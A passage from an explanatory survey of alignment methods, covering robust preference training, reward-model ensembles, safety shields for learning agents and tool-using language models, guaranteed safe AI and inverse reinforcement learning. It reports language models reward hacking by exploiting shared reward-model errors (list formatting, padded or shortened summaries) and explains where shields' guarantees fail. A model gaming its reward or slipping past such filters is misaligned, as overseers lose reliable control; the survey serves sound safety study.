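The uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the groups that the designer has defined. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, point out that it treats the data within each group as fixed. Ramesh and colleagues adapted the method to preference training in 2024. Jian and Yang tested a version of it on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with six groups that a clustering algorithm had found in the data. When only the mixture of groups changed, accuracy on the worst group was 76.8 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for ordinary training.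 When the prompts and preferences also changed, accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower than for ordinary training.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also guard against a faulty reward model by training several and combining their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They borrowed their set-up from Gao and colleagues, with a model of 7 billion parameters as the gold reward and proxies of between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments they also reversed a quarter of the preference labels, since people often disagree about which answer is better. They compared three ways of scoring an answer:

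- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores, which is maximin with the five models as the uncertainty set
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores

Coste and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters. They combined the models' scores by taking the lowest score (the worst-case rule), the average minus a variance penalty, or the plain average. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The first two showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the first two also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. For the worst-case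 rule, Coste and colleagues cite two general textbooks on optimisation and no work on robust optimisation or maximin decisions.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether five such models are different enough. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers from a language model trained against one of them. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed most.

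An ensemble drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In a task where models summarised Reddit posts, the researchers used best-of-n sampling and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model. It won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90 per cent with an ensemble from five. Averaging the scores was usually among the best ways to combine them, and taking the minimum did worse overall.

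But even the more varied ensemble shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them:

- A model trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether or not people had preferred them.
- A model trained to write good summaries doubled their length and copied more from the original.
- A model trained to write accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

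Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models can disagree near their training data yet make the same errors far from it. Such an error is like the price of fuel in the planning example. Suppose half the variance of each model's error comes from an error they all share, and the other half is independent. Averaging five models then reduces the standard deviation of the error by 23 per cent, and averaging a million reduces it by only 29 per cent. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with the shared error either, because it lowers an answer's score only when the models disagree.

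Evaluators can share the errors too. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a language model that had never seen those data. Reward hacking appeared more often under the second evaluator. Coste and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, because their gold reward is a neural network. If it and the five proxies all overrate the same bad answer, that answer counts as a success in the experiment.

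Ensembles that use less compute may share even more errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single network with three output layers, each producing its own score, and found that it did about as well as three separate models. This could mean that sharing a network does little harm, or that the separate models already had most of their errors in common. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews several such designs, an earlier comparison found that giving each member its own small set of extra weights throughout the network reduced reward hacking more than giving it only its own output layer.

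### Preparing for different preferences

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is the best-known way to train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected, it computes a margin m, which is large if training has made the preferred answer much more likely relative to the rejected one. It then minimises the average of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The robust versions minimise the largest value this average takes over a set of distributions near the training data.

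*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) allows the whole distribution of prompts, answers and preferences to change. It develops one method for the Wasserstein distance and another for the KL divergence. The KL method weights each training pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so pairs the model gets wrong count for more, and a smaller τ makes the effect stronger. Mislabelled pairs also tend to have a high loss, so this weighting can amplify label errors.

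In their first experiment, the training preferences mostly favoured text expressing fear, and the test preferences shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while both robust methods stayed stable. The researchers also trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on standard benchmarks. Compared with ordinary DPO, one setting of the KL method raised the largest model's score from 0.62 to 0.75 for following instructions and from 0.03 to 0.22 for mathematics, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.36 for multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks measure ability, so they provide little evidence of how well a model suits people with different preferences. Ordinary DPO may also have been a weak baseline here. Jian and Yang used it to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on different data, and the model scored 0.754 for following instructions and 0.195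 for mathematics.

Xu and colleagues prove that their methods find the right parameters as the data grow, but their bound on the error shrinks slowly. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues don't know whether a better proof could remove this difference.

Other researchers chose narrower sets. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, guard against changes in the prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats only the preference labels as uncertain, arguing that more data will resolve the other uncertainties but not people's disagreements. Jian and Yang allow for changes in the mixture of groups, the prompts and the labels, with a separate limit on each.

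For the labels, Jian and Yang assume that up to a fraction ρ of people might prefer the other answer. If m is positive, the loss for a pair becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρm

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as m grows, but this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is 2.9, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence that a person would prefer the first answer. This is *label smoothing*, an older technique that trains a network towards 95 per cent confidence instead of 100.

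| Method | What may change | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandal and colleagues | Prompts | How people judge a given pair of answers |
| *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | Preference labels | Prompts and answers |
| Xu and colleagues | All of these together, within one overall limit | Anything further from the data than the limit |
| Jian and Yang | Mixture of groups, prompts and labels | The pairs of answers |

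When Jian and Yang tested all three of their changes together on the Qwen model, their method reached 79.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.8 for Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein method and 76.4 for ordinary DPO. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the Wasserstein method scored lower than ordinary DPO, at 81.2 per cent against 82.6. Its average across all the tests was also higher than ordinary DPO's on Qwen and lower on Llama.

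Both papers draw openly on operations research. They cite the modern literature on distributionally robust optimisation, and Jian and Yang use a form of rectangularity to split the worst case into steps. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the analogy with robust control "direct", with shifted preference data in place of a shifted plant.

The analogy is less reassuring about reward hacking. A control engineer puts the plants that the controller might face into the uncertainty set. But a language model in training produces new answers, which may look nothing like those in the data. Jian and Yang keep the recorded pairs of answers fixed, and a KL set can only reweight recorded pairs, so neither approach includes a kind of answer that people have never judged. A Wasserstein set can include such an answer only if it is close enough to a recorded one.

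These sets also allow for little error that all the labellers share. If nearly all labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, changing the mix of groups or prompts still leaves the wrong answer ahead. Allowing 5 per cent of the labels to flip slightly weakens the preference the model learns for the wrong answer, but doesn't reverse it. Xu and colleagues leave the use of their methods against reward hacking to future work.

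## Does a safety filter make a learning agent safe?

A designer who can't correct an agent's objective can still restrict what the agent does. Suppose the lamp shop's ordering software maximises the number of lamps sold, but a separate program reduces any order that would put more than twelve lamps on the shelf. The shop then earns about £8 a day instead of losing £80. It would earn £14 with six lamps, so the cap prevents most but not all of the loss caused by the wrong objective.

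A *safety filter*, or *shield*, is a component that checks each proposed action and replaces dangerous ones. The cap on orders is a very simple filter, because a huge order does its harm immediately. More often, a dangerous action breaks no rule when the agent takes it but makes a later disaster unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

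### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve and tries to keep the heating bill low. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

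1. The designer writes the safety rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", so G(level < 100) says that the tank never overflows. X means "at the next step", and G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)) says that a valve that has just closed stays closed for two more steps.
2. The designer supplies an *abstraction*, a simplified model that allows for everything the plant might do that matters to the rules. For the tank, it covers the level and the flow limits but not the energy use.
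3. A program turns the rules and the abstraction into a game. An opponent picks the flows, the agent picks the valve positions, and the agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. The program computes the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the opponent does. To find it, the program starts with the states that break a rule, adds every state from which the opponent can force the game into that set, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. The remaining states are the winning region.
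5. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or let the agent choose and replace a forbidden choice.

The tank's shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, it could lead to a broken rule no matter what the agent did next.

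They tested shields in four settings:

- Robots in two small grid worlds had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting anything. Only robots without a shield broke the rules. In one grid, the only robot that found the best route had a shield to which it submitted a ranking of three actions, and it received no penalty when the shield corrected it.
- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster.
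- In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent's performance did not change.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute, because their abstractions were very small.

A shielded agent doesn't necessarily learn to behave safely. If the shield replaces a forbidden action and the agent receives the reward for the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. Penalising such proposals helps, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and the safety guarantee covers only the agent and the shield together.

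### Supervisors, games and backup controllers

Control engineers had worked out the central calculation thirty years earlier. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham studied systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. A *supervisor* watches these events and can prevent some of them. In a factory, it can stop a machine from starting but can't stop it from breaking down.

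A set of permitted event sequences is *controllable* if adding any unpreventable event that can follow a permitted sequence gives another permitted sequence. Ramadge and Wonham looked for the largest controllable set that satisfies the designer's rules. A supervisor that enforces this set restricts the plant as little as possible, as a shield does.

Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describes a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close all but one of the doors. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave first and then shuts the other in its room.

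Computer scientists came to the same problem through *reactive synthesis*, which aims to generate a program automatically from a specification. Alonzo Church proposed this in 1957, and in the late 1980s several researchers recast it as a game between the program and its environment. The two communities had worked "largely separately", according to *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016), which shows how to translate the basic problem of supervisory control into one of reactive synthesis. Since a program needs only one winning strategy, the translation must also require the solution to be as permissive as possible, so that the supervisor leaves every safe option open.

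Alshiekh and colleagues credit the idea of a shield to a 2015 paper on reactive synthesis. They cite 24 works, none by Ramadge and Wonham, although their co-author Rüdiger Ehlers knew the older theory well as first author of the 2016 comparison. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a later review by several of the method's inventors, cites the 1987 paper and explains that shielding fits within supervisory control theory. *Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding both to the monitoring of running programs in computer science and to formal supervision in engineering.

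Three other methods from control engineering deal with quantities that vary continuously, such as position and speed. The 2017 paper cites none of them.

- *Reachability analysis* calculates which states a system can get into. Working backwards from a failure, it finds every state from which a disturbance could force that failure whatever the controller did. The Hamilton–Jacobi version does this by solving a differential equation for a continuous form of the game.
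- A *control barrier function* h is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant. The system may move towards the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.
- The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complex controller, which no one can fully verify, with a simple and trusted one. A monitor hands control to the trusted one before the system leaves the region from which the trusted one can recover.

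Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The plane has a sophisticated main controller and a backup based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the plane within the limits the backup can handle.

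### When to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, so a safety filter has to brake by the time the wall is 40 metres away.

All of these methods give the same boundary, which is 40 metres from the wall for a car at 20 m/s. In the game, a car at that speed 39 metres from the wall is outside the winning region. Backward reachability puts it among the states that lead to a crash. In a Simplex design, full braking is the trusted backup, and the monitor switches to it at 40 metres. A suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed. At 20 m/s, it reaches zero at 40 metres.

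The barrier function also makes the filter act earlier and more gently. With α = 0.5 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may not accelerate once it is 80 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres at the full 5 m/s². A filter that checks the car every half second needs about 10 metres of extra margin, because the car travels that far between checks.

Now suppose the road is wet and allows braking at only 4 m/s². The car needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop, so a filter that acts at 40 metres lets it hit the wall at about 9 m/s. The calculation is correct, but the certificate of safety is false because the road doesn't match the model. If the designer assumes 4 m/s² instead, the filter works on both roads but brakes 10 metres earlier than necessary on the dry one.

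### Where the guarantee runs out

According to Könighofer and colleagues, a shield's guarantee is relative to its model. For example, a shield can't ensure that a vision system correctly identifies an object. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the plant does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. This convention lets the solver ignore impossible events, but the protection ends as soon as the model turns out to be wrong. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from the training simulator. This saves the designer work, but any difference between the simulator and the real world carries over into the shield.

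A filter also needs a safe action to choose. If none exists, no one can compute a shield, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical answer is to lower the safety requirements. Designers also need a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system ends up outside the winning region. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine. The pump can always fall back on withholding a dose, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In a Simplex design, engineers also have to verify that the simple controller runs on time and that faults in the complex one can't corrupt it.

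The amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. If a program divides each variable into 100 steps, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 states, while a drone described by twelve variables has 10²⁴. Ramadge and Wonham described the same problem in factories, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. Thirty machines with three states each have about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, and suggest leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination.

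A coarser grid has fewer states but makes the shield more cautious. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) points out that a shield blocks too much if its grid fits the system's motion badly, and that sometimes no grid works. The paper proposes changing the variables before applying the grid. For the braking car, one could replace distance with h, which turns the curved safety boundary into a straight line. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds an approximate shield by sampling the system's behavior, because exact shields are intractable for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. In their experiments, agents did better when the shield was on during training than when it was added afterwards.

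A filter can also reduce the computation by checking only one escape route. Before each action, it simulates that action followed by the backup controller, and allows the action if the simulation ends safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on such a backup. Checking one route avoids calculating the whole winning region, but it may make the filter too strict. If the only backup is full braking, the filter makes a car travelling at 20 m/s start braking 40 metres from an obstacle that it could easily have steered around.

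Often the filter can't observe everything that matters. Ramadge and Wonham describe two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the supervisor can't detect vehicles at one of the junctions. It prevents a collision by holding the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding good policies under partial observation is hard and sometimes impossible for any algorithm, but one can still build a conservative shield that permits only some of the safe actions.

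Filters can also combine to bring a system to a halt. Suppose one filter lets a company's software pay an invoice only after archiving it, and another lets it archive an invoice only after paying it. With either filter alone the software can finish the job, but with both it can do neither step. Ramadge and Wonham call a supervisor *nonblocking* if the system it controls can always complete its task, and they show that two nonblocking supervisors may block when combined. The halted software breaks neither safety rule, so a test that checks only for broken rules would not detect the problem.

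Computer scientists distinguish *safety properties*, which say that something bad never happens, from *liveness properties*, which say that something good eventually happens. A parked car meets a requirement never to hit a wall, but not a requirement to reach its destination eventually. A drone that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive, so no finite record can prove that it has broken a rule to arrive eventually. A shield can at least keep the drone out of states in which arriving is impossible, for instance by not letting it drain its battery. Könighofer and colleagues explain that guaranteeing arrival needs a further assumption, such as that the agent keeps trying random actions. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) builds progress into the filter itself by also requiring the system to converge towards a target.

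### Safe at every step or safe on average

When no action is completely safe, a shield has to permit some risk, and small risks add up. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, the agent chooses at each step between action A, which is safe, and action B, which has a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The designer wants the total chance of disaster to be at most 10 per cent.

A typical probabilistic shield permits an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting as safely as possible afterwards. It permits B at the first step because the agent could then choose A three times. If nothing goes wrong, it permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time has a 34 per cent chance of disaster, although the shield approved every step. The shield could count the risks already taken, but this is harder to compute and tends to make the shield too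 conservative. It could also ban B, but in many systems a similar ban would leave the agent with no permitted action.

Allowing some risk can be worthwhile. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered packages among buildings while wind sometimes pushed it off course. Without a shield, it learned a short, narrow route with a fairly high risk of collision. With a shield that allowed no risk, it took the long way round. With shields that allowed a 3 or 5 per cent risk over 20 steps, it took a middle route, learned faster and earned more reward than in either other case.

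A *constrained MDP* limits the total instead. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

In the four-step example, the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of disaster. With d = 0.1, the agent may take B only once. Charnes and Cooper's chance constraints have the same form, since a probability is the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1.

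The best policy in a constrained MDP may choose between actions at random. Suppose a fast route has a 2 per cent risk of an accident, a slow route has none, and the average risk must not exceed 1 per cent. The best policy takes the fast route half the time, chosen at random. A filter that applied the 1 per cent limit to each trip would always forbid the fast route.

*Safe RLHF*, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this approach to language models. People judge separately how helpful and how harmful answers are. Developers train a reward model on the judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on the judgements of harm, then train the language model to

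maximise E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − d)

The weight λ rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

A limit on average harm allows the harm to fall on one group. A model that gives a harmful answer to one person in a hundred meets a 1 per cent limit, even if the same kind of person gets the harmful answer every time. In Safe RLHF, the cost model gives harmless answers negative scores, so many very safe answers can offset a dangerous one. The cost model also only approximates harm, and training can exploit its errors as it can exploit a reward model's. The tank's rule, by contrast, refers to a water level that a sensor can measure.

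### Shields for language-model agents

Many language models now act through software tools, for instance by sending emails, running code or placing orders. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built shields that check these actions before or while the model carries them out.

*AgentSpec* lets users write rules in a small programming language. According to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement mechanism. The lamp shop's owner could write a rule that is triggered by any new order, checks whether the order would bring the stock above twelve, and if so asks for approval. According to *SkillSentry* (2026), *ShieldAgent* extracts rules from written policy documents and checks the agent's recorded actions against them. This saves the user from writing rules, but if *ShieldAgent* misreads a policy, it will enforce the wrong rule.

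The newer papers often cite the older work. *SiLR* (2026) and *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor that predicts an agent's future behaviour, both cite Alshiekh and colleagues. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime safety for agents that use tools, cites the early work on shield synthesis and Alpern and Schneider's paper on recognising safety and liveness.

But a rule about individual actions omits the most important part of a shield, the calculation of which states lead to disaster. A filter that only forbids a car from touching the wall, and looks one metre ahead, is useless at 20 m/s because the car can't stop in time. Making that calculation for an agent that sends emails would require a model of what every recipient might do. *Human-AI Safety* gives the example of a chatbot helping someone heat food, which should specify a microwave-safe bowl because the danger arises only when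 the person acts on the advice.

*Pro2Guard* models an agent's behaviour as a *Markov chain*, a list of states with the probability of moving from each to the next. It estimates the chance of reaching an unsafe state so that it can intervene early. Its estimates depend on those probabilities staying roughly the same when the task or the model changes. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* argues that such tools still guarantee nothing about the effects of an action once it reaches an outside system. It proposes checking each action against the real state of that system before carrying it out.

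These shields can usually fall back on refusing an action, but a refusal halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent has taken money out of one account and the shield then blocks the payment into another, the money is missing from both.

*SiLR* deals with a related problem in agents that work on an electricity grid. Suppose two power lines are overloaded and no single action can relieve both. A filter that accepts only actions leading to a fully safe state rejects every partial repair, so the grid stays overloaded. *SiLR* simulates each action one step ahead and compares the violations line by line, so it can accept an action that relieves one line without making another worse. This makes recovery possible in many cases. But the filter could still block recovery if that requires briefly overloading another line, and a one-step simulation doesn't show whether full recovery is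 still possible after a partial repair.

*MENTOR* (2026) compares shields of this kind on several features, including whether they enforce the order of actions and whether their decisions are deterministic. A shield that uses a language model to judge actions can decide differently about the same action, which rules out the kind of proof that Alshiekh and colleagues gave. The comparison also covers whether a shield keeps track of unfulfilled duties, such as sending a customer a confirmation, and prevents the agent from ending the task before fulfilling them. This only partly solves the problem of progress, because an agent that can't end the task early could still go on forever without sending the confirmation.

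### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much more ambitious version of the same idea. It combines a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that says which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the abstraction, the temporal-logic rules and the game solver in shielding. The guarantee can be a probability, and the designer can use several world models at once.

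Such a guarantee depends on the verifier's model, as the braking car shows. Suppose the designers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² and a 10 per cent chance that they can manage only 4. If the filter acts at 40 metres, the verifier can guarantee that the chance of a crash is at most 10 per cent. If it acts at 50 metres, the verifier can guarantee that the chance is zero. But the car needs 200 metres to stop on ice that allows only 1 m/s², so both guarantees are false if the model leaves out ice.

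Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the world model cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much, though it doesn't have to be complete. In the example, the designers would include ice. If the car had no way to detect ice, the filter would have to act 200 metres from every obstacle, which would make the car useless in a city. A broader model makes the guarantee more likely to be true, but it also makes the system less likely to be able to do its job.

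*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities but says that sound world models "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests building systems from smaller verified components. Ramadge and Wonham's results support that suggestion for rules that only forbid things, because two supervisors that each enforce such a rule can run together and enforce both. But their results also show that someone has to check separately that the combined system can still finish its tasks.

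The *Consensus* also describes extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as code that a computer can prove correct, which avoids having to verify the network directly. It gives the example of a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket and could write the method as a program, but could not write down how they recognise their own mother. Similarly, developers could verify an AI system's braking rule long before they could verify how it recognises a pedestrian.

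## Is learning what people want from their choices a new problem?

A safety filter restricts an agent whose objective may be wrong. Designers can also try to infer the right objective from people's choices. AI researchers took up this problem around 2000, but a control engineer had posed a version of it in 1964, and psychologists, economists and decision analysts had studied other versions.

### From controllers to rewards

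In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the usual question of optimal control by starting with a controller and looking for every objective that it optimises.

Suppose an error x grows by itself, and a controller pushes back with u = −kx, so that dx/dt = x + u. The cost to minimise is the total of qx² + u² over time, where q is the weight on errors relative to effort. The optimal controller has k = 1 + √(1 + q), and solving for q gives

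q = k(k − 2)

A controller with k = 3 therefore behaves as if squared errors mattered three times as much as squared effort. With k = 1.5 the loop is still stable, but q, the weight on squared error, is −0.75. That would mean the designer likes errors, so no sensible cost of this form makes that controller optimal.

Kalman's main theorem covers linear plants with any number of state variables and a single control. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency, where L is the combined response of plant and controller. This means the feedback must not amplify disturbances at any frequency. In the example, k must be at least 2. The loop is stable whenever k exceeds 1, so every optimal controller in the example has the tolerance for a weak actuator that Safonov and Athans later proved more generally.

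With one state variable, the controller determines q exactly. With ten, a quadratic penalty on the state has 55 coefficients but the control law has only ten, which means that many penalties fit the same behaviour. *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND report, posed the same question for Bellman's method.

Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward they are maximising. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) explains that Kalman's version assumed the policy and the plant (the system being controlled) were both known, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from noisy demonstrations and may not have a model of the plant. An Alignment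 Forum post co-written by Owain Evans notes that Stuart Russell in particular has proposed the method as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

A program that only needs to copy people doesn't have to learn what reward they are pursuing. But if the cost of storing a lamp overnight rose from £1 to £5, a program that copied the lamp shop's staff would keep restocking to six, while one that had learned they were maximising profit would switch to two. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's well-known argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes. They trace the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour from Kalman, through Keeney and Raiffa's work on utility and Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand, to Russell's first paper on it in 1998.

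### What behaviour leaves open

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. To address this, Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit, the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rules out trivial answers, but it is a convention and not evidence about what the person wants.

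People who sometimes choose worse options reveal more, because the frequency of each choice shows how much better one option is than another. Many methods assume that a person in state s picks action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b))

where Q is the long-term value of an action and the sum runs over all available actions b. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that two fields arrived at this same model by different routes. Econometricians assumed that people maximise a reward plus random influences that only they can see. In a famous study from 1987, John Rust used such a model to infer costs from a bus company manager's decisions about when to replace engines. AI researchers instead assumed that people earn a bonus for varying their actions. No record of states and actions can tell the two explanations apart.

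Even unlimited data of this kind leave the reward undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v of the state, the observed behaviour is optimal for the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where λ measures how random the choices are, γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one, and s′ is the next state. In a shop with seven possible stock levels and five order sizes, the reward consists of 35 numbers. The choice probabilities determine 28 of them, since the five probabilities at each stock level must add up to 1. The other seven are free, one for each stock level.

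People's choices may not show how their reward is divided between the present and the future. One student may study every evening because she enjoys it, while another dislikes studying but wants the degree. They behave alike, but if the university cancelled the exam, only the first would still have a reason to study.

Changing the reward by such a v is a form of *potential shaping*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping and positive rescaling together only rescale or shift the total reward of each course of events. This is harmless if the shaping term depends on the state that actually follows. But a reward that depends only on the present state and action, like the one above, has the old environment's probabilities built into it, and may lead to bad choices when those probabilities change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement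 Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that behaviour also does not determine the reward of anything the person never does.

An observer can remove most of the ambiguity by watching the same person in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor γ. Cao and colleagues prove that either is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In 2002, the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had found another way, which is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. This assumption supplies the missing number for each state, but an observer of human values would need another source for those numbers.

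### Asking instead of watching

Decision analysts can ask questions that no one would face in ordinary life. In their 1976 book, Keeney and Raiffa explained how to build a *multi-attribute utility function*, which combines several aims into one score. They had used the approach in a study of airport plans for Mexico City, with six attributes that included cost, travel time and noise. In the simplest case the function is

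u(x) = Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

where uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of attribute i to 1 for the best, and the weights kᵢ add up to 1. To find the weight on noise, the analyst describes an airport that is best on noise and worst on everything else. The client compares it with a gamble that gives the best level of every attribute with probability p and the worst level of every attribute otherwise. The value of p at which the client is indifferent is the weight.

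The analyst also has to check that the client's utility can be calculated by adding up a separate value for each attribute. One test is to ask the client to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives either a cheap, quiet airport or an expensive, noisy one, and the second gives either a cheap, noisy airport or an expensive, quiet one. If the sum is suitable, the client will be indifferent, because the chances of each cost and each noise level are the same in both tosses. If the client cares how cost and noise are combined, the analyst needs a more complicated formula.

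These questions work for the same reason that Cao and colleagues' second environment does. The analyst varies the situation until different utility functions would lead to different answers.

But the answers depend on how the analyst asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between a bet with a likely small win and a bet with an unlikely large one. Many chose the likely win but named a higher selling price for the other bet. In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of participants did this every time they had chosen the likely win. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in 1979, using real money and careful controls, and failed.

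Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar effect in 1988 with two road-safety programmes. One would limit deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only about 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the first. It seems that people give extra weight to whatever they consider most important when they choose directly, and that naming a price makes them weigh the money too.

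Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already have. Decision analysts can partly deal with this by asking for the same judgement in several ways, showing the client where the answers conflict and letting the client revise them. The result is a considered judgement, but one partly shaped by the analyst's questions.

### The scoring formula behind human feedback

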